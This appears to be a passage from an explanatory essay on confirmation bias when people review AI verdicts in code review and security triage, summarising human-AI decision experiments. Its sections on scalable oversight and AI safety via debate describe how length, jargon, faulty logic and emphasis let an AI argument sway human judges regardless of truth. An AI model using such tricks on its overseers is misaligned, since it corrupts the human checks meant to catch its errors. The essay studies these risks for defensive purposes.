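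Most of this evidence is about the bias, not about whether judging first reduces it. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a criminal's face with three possible matches. The matches came with randomly assigned similarity scores in one task and details about past crimes in the other. Participants thought faces with higher scores looked more like the criminal, and they more often picked the person who had supposedly committed similar crimes. All the matches were innocent, but 74% of participants identified one as the criminal in the task with scores and 57% in the task with crime details.

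This is a good reason to hide irrelevant details, but it doesn't show how many mistakes staged release would prevent. Scores from a real AI, unlike random numbers, also carry some information that reviewers lose when the scores are withheld. Even in forensic science, it remains unclear how investigators could apply the method when they examine a crime scene, according to *Decision-making at the crime scene*.

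### Hiding who wrote the code

At Google, Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues tested one form of blinding on real code reviews, using a browser extension they built to hide the author's name from reviewers (*Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*). In early 2019, 300 engineers used it for about two weeks and reported on 5,217 reviews, while 95 others reviewed code as usual.

Reviewers correctly guessed the author in 77% of ordinary reviews, usually because they recognised the part of the software or the type of change, or because the author had contacted them. In reviews of coding practice, which Google assigns to reviewers at random, they guessed correctly in 5%.

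Hiding names did not significantly change the time that reviewers spent, and engineers were no more likely to reverse the changes later. More reversals would have suggested that reviewers had missed more problems, but reversals are a crude measure of quality because many mistakes never lead to one. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also did not test whether reviewers became less biased.

A third of those who answered a question about the main benefit described more thorough reviews. One reviewer who couldn't tell whether the author was an expert said that "it made me pay more attention to the content than I would have otherwise". However, 36% saw no benefit or weren't sure there was one, often because they knew who the author was anyway.

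The high rate of correct guesses suggests that teams may find it hard to hide an AI's verdict. If the AI puts the most suspicious alerts at the top of the queue, analysts can infer the verdict from an alert's position. Hiding only the "harmless" labels wouldn't work either, because analysts would soon learn that a missing label means "harmless". A team could instead pick some alerts at random, hide every label on them and shuffle them.

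Teams also need to consider which source labels to hide. Students in the patch experiment deferred to a "security tool", so hiding that label might have protected them. But practitioners in the eye-tracking study spent longer on code labelled as AI-written, so hiding that label could remove a useful warning.

### Does deciding first invite false confirmation?

Deciding first stops the AI from shaping a reviewer's initial judgement, but it also gives the reviewer an opinion that a mistaken AI can confirm. A reviewer who writes "safe" and then sees the same verdict from the AI may feel that the code has passed two independent checks. Without that earlier opinion, the reviewer would at least have reason to know that there had been only one check.

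The physicians in the ear-infection study all answered before seeing the AI's answer, and none changed a wrong answer that the AI endorsed. Buçinca and colleagues expected their 30-second delay to work partly because people would form a guess while they waited, then check whether the AI's explanation supported it. This check is a positive test, and it can fail if the guess and the explanation share the same mistake.

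Rosenbacke and colleagues warn about false confirmation but still advise physicians to decide before they consult an AI. They also suggest reminding physicians of this danger and encouraging them to question the AI's explanations.

Their advice to decide first is defensible because many shared mistakes would happen in either order. Suppose the AI misses 200 of 1,000 flaws, and a reviewer working alone misses a fifth of flaws, independently of the AI. A reviewer who decides first would miss 40 of those 200, and the AI's matching verdicts would falsely confirm those mistakes. A reviewer who sees the AI's verdicts first and copies half of them would miss the same 40, plus 80 that they would have found alone.

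Reviewers lose this advantage if they abandon their own findings when the AI disagrees. The physicians gave up 30% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. At that rate, a reviewer who found 160 of the flaws the AI missed would drop 48 of them, leaving 88 missed.

Rejecting correct advice could do even more damage than false confirmation. Working alone, the reviewer would also miss 160 flaws that the AI had found. The physicians rejected 71% of the AI's correct advice when it contradicted them. A reviewer who did the same would leave about 114 of those flaws in place, nearly three times the number of false confirmations. The physicians' rates only illustrate the risk, but they suggest that false confirmation may not be the main harm of committing to an answer first.

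A team can limit both problems by keeping every finding open, whether it came from the reviewer or the AI, until someone produces evidence against it. Like the forensic procedure, this rule would require reviewers to document why they changed their minds. If nobody wrongly dismissed a real flaw, the team would miss only the 40 that neither the reviewer nor the AI had found.

The team could also compare the two verdicts itself, without showing the reviewer the AI's verdict. The AI's agreement then couldn't make the reviewer overconfident, although it could still make the team overconfident.

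The reply to the objection assumes that reviewers who decide first search as hard as they otherwise would, but their first judgement may be careless if they expect the AI to catch whatever they miss. They may also stop as soon as the AI agrees, although a little more checking would have exposed some of the 40 shared mistakes.

### What evidence would decide the question?

A randomised trial could give reviewers the same code changes, some with known flaws, under five conditions. One group would work alone, and another would see the AI's verdict from the start. A third would decide first and then see the verdict. A fourth would decide without seeing it, and the researchers would combine the reviewers' answers with the AI's by a fixed rule. A fifth would see the verdict after a delay without having to commit to an answer first, to separate the effect of committing from the effect of having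 time to think.

The most informative cases would be flaws that the AI misses and that people working alone often miss too. If reviewers who decide first catch fewer of these than reviewers who see the AI's verdict from the start, the objection is right. Researchers should also record which files reviewers open after the AI agrees with them, and how confident they become. If those who decided first became more certain and checked less, while missing more flaws than the other groups, that would be good evidence that committing to a judgment first had strengthened their confirmation bias.

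The trial would also need to count rejected corrections and false alarms, since a design could reduce false confirmations while making the overall result worse. It would need about 180 flaw reviews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in shared misses from 12% to 4%, and more if each person reviewed several flaws, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

### Costs in time and lost context

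When flaws are rare, judging a change before seeing the AI's answer takes a lot of reviewer time for each extra flaw caught. Suppose that 2% of changes contain a serious flaw, and that an unaided first judgement adds ten minutes to each review. If this step cuts the share of serious flaws that both the reviewer and the AI miss from 12% to 4%, it prevents one missed flaw for roughly every 104 hours of extra work. For changes to login or payment code, where perhaps 10% contain a serious flaw, it takes about 21 hours. A team could therefore require an unaided judgement for all changes to sensitive code and for only a random sample of other changes.

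If an analyst takes ten minutes to form an independent opinion during an attack, the intruder may have ten more minutes in the mailbox. Analysts should therefore see the AI's warnings immediately, even if this makes their judgement less independent. A second analyst could still review the incident later without seeing the AI's label.

Reviewers may also resist the extra effort. One expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* suggests that professionals making high-stakes decisions may accept the extra work, but people doing routine work usually abandon systems that demand more thought. Alert triage is both routine and high-stakes, so it is hard to predict how analysts would respond.

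Hiding information can also remove something the reviewer needs. In the Google experiment, 48% of those who described the main drawback mentioned lost context, such as the reason for a change, its urgency or how well the author knew the code. Another 21% said it was harder to talk to the author.

Reviewers sometimes need to know who wrote a change to judge whether it is secure. In one case, someone had added themselves to the list of people who control a piece of code, and the reviewer needed to know who it was before approving the change, but the extension had hidden the name. Murphy-Hill and colleagues therefore recommend a button that reveals the author when necessary. Reviewers used such a button in fewer than 1% of the reviews in the experiment.

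## Do prompts to look for contrary evidence help?

Asking people to consider how they might be wrong can reduce bias, but more elaborate versions have mostly shown no benefit in controlled tests. In the most relevant experiment, developers found many more security flaws when instructed to look for them. The other experiments involved intelligence analysts, law students and members of the public, so applying their results to technical review takes some inference.

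### Why asking people to be fair isn't enough

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared two ways of correcting bias. They told some people to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and led others to consider the opposite of what they believed. The two experiments, with 150 people, covered how people judge new evidence on social issues and how they test an impression of someone's personality. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair in both experiments.

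Lord and colleagues think bias often comes from failing to consider possibilities that conflict with a current belief. Telling people to be fair does not supply the missing possibility, and people with confirmation bias already think they are being fair. An analyst who believes a login is harmless may respond to "be objective" by rereading the same evidence. Asking "what would the mailbox log show if a thief had logged in?" gives the analyst a reason to open the log.

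Memory may be part of the explanation. In an experiment by Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), experts gave estimates further from a suggested number if they first listed arguments against it. The researchers theorize that a number brings to mind facts that fit it, and that listing objections also brings to mind facts that don't. The US National Academies note that people naturally find reasons for a favoured explanation but can produce contrary reasons if required to.

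Prompts to look for contrary evidence work only if people know something that counts against their view. An analyst who has never heard of thieves forwarding a victim's mail won't think to look for it, however the question is worded.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Considering the opposite is simple when there are two explanations. For harder cases, Richards Heuer developed a method for intelligence analysts called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Heuer had noticed that analysts tend to pick the explanation that seems most likely, find evidence that fits it and stop, although most of that evidence would also fit others.

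Heuer's chapter on the method sets out eight steps, which an analyst could apply to the 3 a.m. login. The first is to list every reasonable explanation, preferably with colleagues, because people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities alone. The analyst might list three: the employee is travelling, a thief has the password, or the employee is secretly copying company mail. Heuer advises keeping an explanation until there is evidence against it. A lack of evidence for a thief isn't enough to rule one out, since a careful thief would leave little evidence.

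In the second step, the analyst lists the evidence, including assumptions and anything that should be present but isn't. In the third, the analyst makes a table with a row for each piece of evidence and a column for each explanation, then works along each row, asking whether that evidence fits each explanation.

| Evidence | Employee is travelling | Thief has the password | Employee is copying mail |
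|---|---|---|---|
| The password was correct | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The calendar lists a conference in that country | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The account began forwarding mail to an outside address | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits |
| The employee's badge opened the office door at home that morning | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits |
| The same internet address had just tried 30 colleagues' accounts | Doesn't fit | Fits | Doesn't fit |

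As before, the correct password doesn't help the analyst choose. The forwarding and the badge are evidence against travel, but they don't distinguish a thief from a dishonest employee. Only the attempts on other accounts do that, because an employee copying their own mail would have no obvious reason to make them.

In the fourth step, the analyst removes evidence that doesn't help distinguish between the explanations, and rewords, combines or adds explanations as needed. In the fifth, the analyst works down each column and tries to reject that explanation. The explanation with the least evidence against it is usually the most likely. In this example that is theft, which has no evidence against it, while secret copying has one item against it and travel has three.

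The sixth step is to ask what would happen if the most important evidence were wrong. If many customers of one service share the internet address, someone else may have tried the other accounts, and secret copying becomes plausible again. The seventh step is to report how likely every explanation is, not just the leading one. The last step is to state in advance what would change the conclusion, such as proof that the login came from the employee's own laptop.

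The calendar entry shows a weakness in the scoring. A conference in that country is much more likely to be in the calendar if the employee is travelling than if a thief happened to log in from there, so the entry is evidence for travel. The scoring leaves it out because it counts only the items that don't fit. Heuer suggests that analysts can estimate probabilities instead, which would capture the difference, and insists that the analyst, not the table, must make the decision.

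### Does the method work?

The main test involved 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had been trained in the method and told to use it. They estimated how likely it was that a detained man belonged to each of four tribes, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him. The analysts using the method were no more accurate than the others, and may have been slightly less accurate. Their probabilities were also less coherent (coherent probabilities for the four tribes would, for example, add up to 100%).

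In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined how the same analysts had worked. Most of the trained analysts did not follow the rule of counting only contrary evidence, and 80% of the untrained analysts drew up a similar table without being told to. Few people in either group relied only on supporting evidence, so there was little confirmation bias for the method to correct.

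The task may also have been poorly suited to the method. It supplied all the explanations and the exact figures, whereas a security analyst often has to think of the explanations and look for evidence. The method's first two steps might help more with that, but this experiment did not test them.

In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a case with a main suspect and let them choose which questions to investigate from a list. Some students learned to analyse competing hypotheses, and the others received general information about bias. Both groups chose more questions that might clear the suspect than questions that might incriminate him, and their ratings of his guilt did not differ. Only about a third of the students who had learned the method said they had used its table.

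Because the comparison group had also learned about bias, the experiment can't show whether the method is better than no help. In another small, early experiment, the method reduced confirmation bias among non-analysts but not among analysts. Whitesmith reported in 2019 that the method did not reduce confirmation bias in an intelligence scenario.

These results are a good reason not to require all eight steps for every alert. They are less informative about the question in the third step, whether a piece of evidence would look the same under another explanation. That question is still worth asking without the rest of the method.

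### Asking developers to look for security flaws

A much simpler instruction had a large effect in *Less is More*, by Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022). They asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java code that registered users for a website. The code had two security flaws. It could write users' private details to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

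The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four sets of instructions, two of which included a checklist. The longer checklist came from a widely used security guide and included items that didn't apply to the code. The shorter one contained only relevant items.

| Instructions | People | Found the error-log flaw | Found the password flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
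| Review it for security issues | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The paper gives the last figure as 61%, but 28 of the 41 people found the flaw, which is 68%. It also describes people with security instructions as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Averaged over both flaws, the share of people who found them rose from 12% to 54%, a factor of about four and a half.

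Many participants in the first group seem not to have been looking for security flaws. One explained, "I was optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security." Others didn't know enough to recognise the flaws. An instruction can change what people look for without teaching them that MD5 is unsafe, which may be why so many still missed it.

Neither checklist significantly improved on the instruction alone, but the groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of 10 or even 20 percentage points. The results are therefore weak evidence that checklists don't matter, though they are good evidence that the instruction does.

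Braz and colleagues did not measure confirmation bias, and their study did not involve AI. Their instruction probably worked by changing the reviewers' goal, not by making them doubt an opinion they had already formed. They also tried to remove every other problem from the code, so the study can't show whether people looking for security flaws overlook ordinary bugs. In the main analysis, they counted only the two planted flaws, not false alarms.

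Still, the result suggests an easy adjustment for teams that use AI reviewers. If an AI marks a change as safe, the team could ask the human reviewer to find a way to attack it instead of asking them to confirm that it's safe.

### What if the AI argues both sides?

An AI tool could look for contrary evidence itself. Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, which also criticised cognitive forcing, proposes "evaluative AI". The tool gives evidence for and against each option the person is considering, but does not recommend one. For the login, it might report that the conference supports the travel explanation and the mail forwarding counts against it, then give the evidence for and against a stolen password.

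This would help people compare the options, but the tool's choice of evidence could still mislead them.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*, although participants could still ask the AI for its answer. Scalable oversight means finding ways for people, or weaker AI systems, to supervise AI that knows more than they do. In the first of two experiments, 192 people recruited online answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and Lojban, an invented language.

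Participants first gave an answer and a probability that it was right, then questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had tested it on the questions beforehand and gave each participant three that it had answered correctly and one that it had answered incorrectly. Before the conversation, half the participants also read two arguments written by an AI, one for each answer.

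| Result | Conversation only | Arguments for both answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 69% | 73% |
| Rise in the odds people gave the model's answer | About 5-fold | About 3-fold |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done at least as well by accepting all its answers. The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. They did help when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

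The arguments seem to have made people more cautious in general. Those who read them moved less towards the model's answer, but the experiment found no sign that they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They also had a higher calibration error, a score that penalises both confidence in wrong answers and doubt about right ones. The model was usually right, so some of their extra doubt was misplaced.

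Across both groups, participants got the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong beforehand. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer when the participant asked. In another 40, participants noticed contradictions in its answers, pieced the right answer together from several questions, or both. Noticing contradictions would not help with a model that was consistently wrong.

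### Does people's own research correct the AI?

The second experiment by Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time and let them check the AI's claims online. The 106 participants, freelancers in the United Kingdom, each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer, and gave a new probability. They then researched the question for about 20 minutes without AI and gave a final probability. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time.

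Half of them also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list made no significant difference overall, with 73% of final answers correct among people who had it and 74% among those who didn't. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. There was no such difference among the remaining 39, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

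More worryingly, doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, suggesting that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, whether or not it supported the conclusion. In code review, an AI might call a change safe because the new code filters the input and checks the user's permissions. A reviewer who finds the filter may feel reassured even though the permission check is missing.

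The list of questions may have encouraged this. In one example, the first four of six questions were about verifying translations that the AI had relied on. Confirming each claim is a positive test, which can miss whatever the AI left out. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction.

Another possible explanation is that the available sources on some questions are misleading, so anyone researching those questions would have drifted towards the same wrong answers. The researchers could test this by comparing how confident people became in those answers with and without seeing the AI's version.

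The researchers recruited ten people who worked without AI, and 73% of this group's answers were correct, so the AI's answers seem to have added little to what people could find for themselves. Two of the ten, with scores of 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, but two others scored 50% and 58%. Because the group was small and people were not assigned to it at random, we can't tell from this comparison whether the AI's answers did harm.

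Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model did better than either the model alone or people alone. On factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model did worse. People working with the model may have done better overall because they answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This strategy becomes less useful as models can correctly answer more of the questions that people can.

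### An AI devil's advocate

A group can appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the majority whatever they think themselves. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, gave this role to GPT-4o. They formed 12 online groups of four, each with three "senior" members and one "junior" whose bonus supposedly depended on the seniors. Each group made two decisions, such as whom to promote, one with the AI and one without it. The AI posted a counterargument after about every eight messages.

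With the AI, average satisfaction with the decision process rose from 5.1 to 5.6 out of 7, and satisfaction with the outcome from 5.3 to 5.9. People did not feel significantly safer speaking up, although that was one of the main aims. The tasks had no correct answer, so the study can't show whether the decisions improved.

Still, their satisfaction contrasts with the chatbot experiments, where people disliked being contradicted. Perhaps people accept criticism more easily when it is aimed at a group's view rather than one person's. Lee and colleagues also cite research which found that a human devil's advocate can lose the group's acceptance, and that the arguments often seem insincere. An AI can take on this role instead, but its arguments might still seem insincere, since everyone knows that it would have objected to any proposal.

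### Can bias help a group?

Some psychologists think confirmation bias is useful when people disagree. In *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) draw on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' arguments. On this view, each person looks hard for evidence for their own side while the others look for its weaknesses, so the group can examine more evidence and arguments than if each person tried to consider every side alone.

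For example, one reviewer may be convinced that a change is safe and another that it isn't. Each finds the best evidence for their view, then examines the other's. This requires real disagreement, a shared interest in the truth and a willingness to criticise. The overlap between reviewers' comments in the GPT-4 experiment suggests that reviewers who start from the same AI review may have little to disagree about.

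de Jong and colleagues therefore propose that people form their views without AI. An AI then helps them to strengthen their arguments, and finally raises objections so that they can prepare for the group discussion. They would even let it affirm a person's reasoning a little, to make that person more willing to defend it. They have not tested the proposal. The affirmation would be a bad idea in alert triage, where one analyst often closes an alert alone and nobody else ever hears the argument.

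### When persuasive arguments mislead

Presenting both sides helps only if people can tell which side has the better evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate about a detective story in which one AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use a persuasive trick: extra length, needless jargon, faulty logic, or repeated emphasis on information that side had introduced early.

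These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (margin of error 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. The four tricks had similar estimated effects, but none was statistically significant alone. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary arguments may be less misleading.

People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This large difference may not be an effect of order, because there were only four stories and each always opened with the same side. The two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

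Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The first group may have been better reasoners to begin with. Even so, it makes sense for an AI that argues both sides of a security question to rely on evidence a reviewer can check, such as log lines and tests, and to keep the two arguments about the same length.

### Made-up objections, needless doubt and box-ticking

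A language model asked for reasons against a conclusion will usually supply some, even if the conclusion is right, just as GPT-4o defended either answer in the quiz experiment. A reviewer could waste time on an invented objection, or stop reading objections after a few bad ones. Allowing the model to answer "none found" should help, but that answer is weak evidence that the conclusion is right, so the model should list where it looked.

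Even honest objections can make people doubt a correct answer. Suppose that reading the case against an AI's verdict raises a reviewer's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 2 points when the AI is right. Reading it then improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than one time in 11. For "safe" verdicts, however, missing a flaw and doubting sound code are not equally harmful. If missing a flaw is ten times as harmful, the objections are worth reading even when only one "safe" verdict in 100 is wrong. A team could therefore ask for the opposing case mainly when the AI's verdict is "safe".

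People may also answer the prompt without looking for contrary evidence. If a form requires an analyst to enter "contrary evidence considered", a busy analyst will soon learn to type "none". The law students ignored the table they had learned about even though they were under far less time pressure. A better form would ask what the analyst would expect to see if the opposite were true, and which record they opened to check. A colleague can verify that answer later, although an analyst in a hurry could still choose an easy check that was unlikely to find anything.

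### A prompt to try

The prompt below is untested and is meant for an AI assistant that can search an organisation's logs. The experiments by Lord and colleagues support asking for an opposite explanation, though they tested people rather than AI. A similar instruction helped language models in the number puzzle. The requirements for equal length, quoted records and a list of searches are inferences from the problems described above. Before relying on the prompt, a team should try it on past alerts with known causes, including harmless ones, and count how often it leads analysts to the right answer and how often it makes them abandon the right answer.

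> Do not give a verdict on this alert. List at least three explanations, including one in which an attacker is responsible and one in which the activity is harmless. For each, state what the logs should show if it is true, then search for that and report what you find. Quote the log line behind every factual claim. Point out evidence that is equally likely under all the explanations. Give each explanation about equal space. If you find nothing against an explanation, write "none found" and list the systems and times you searched. Finish with the one check that would best distinguish between the two most likely explanations.
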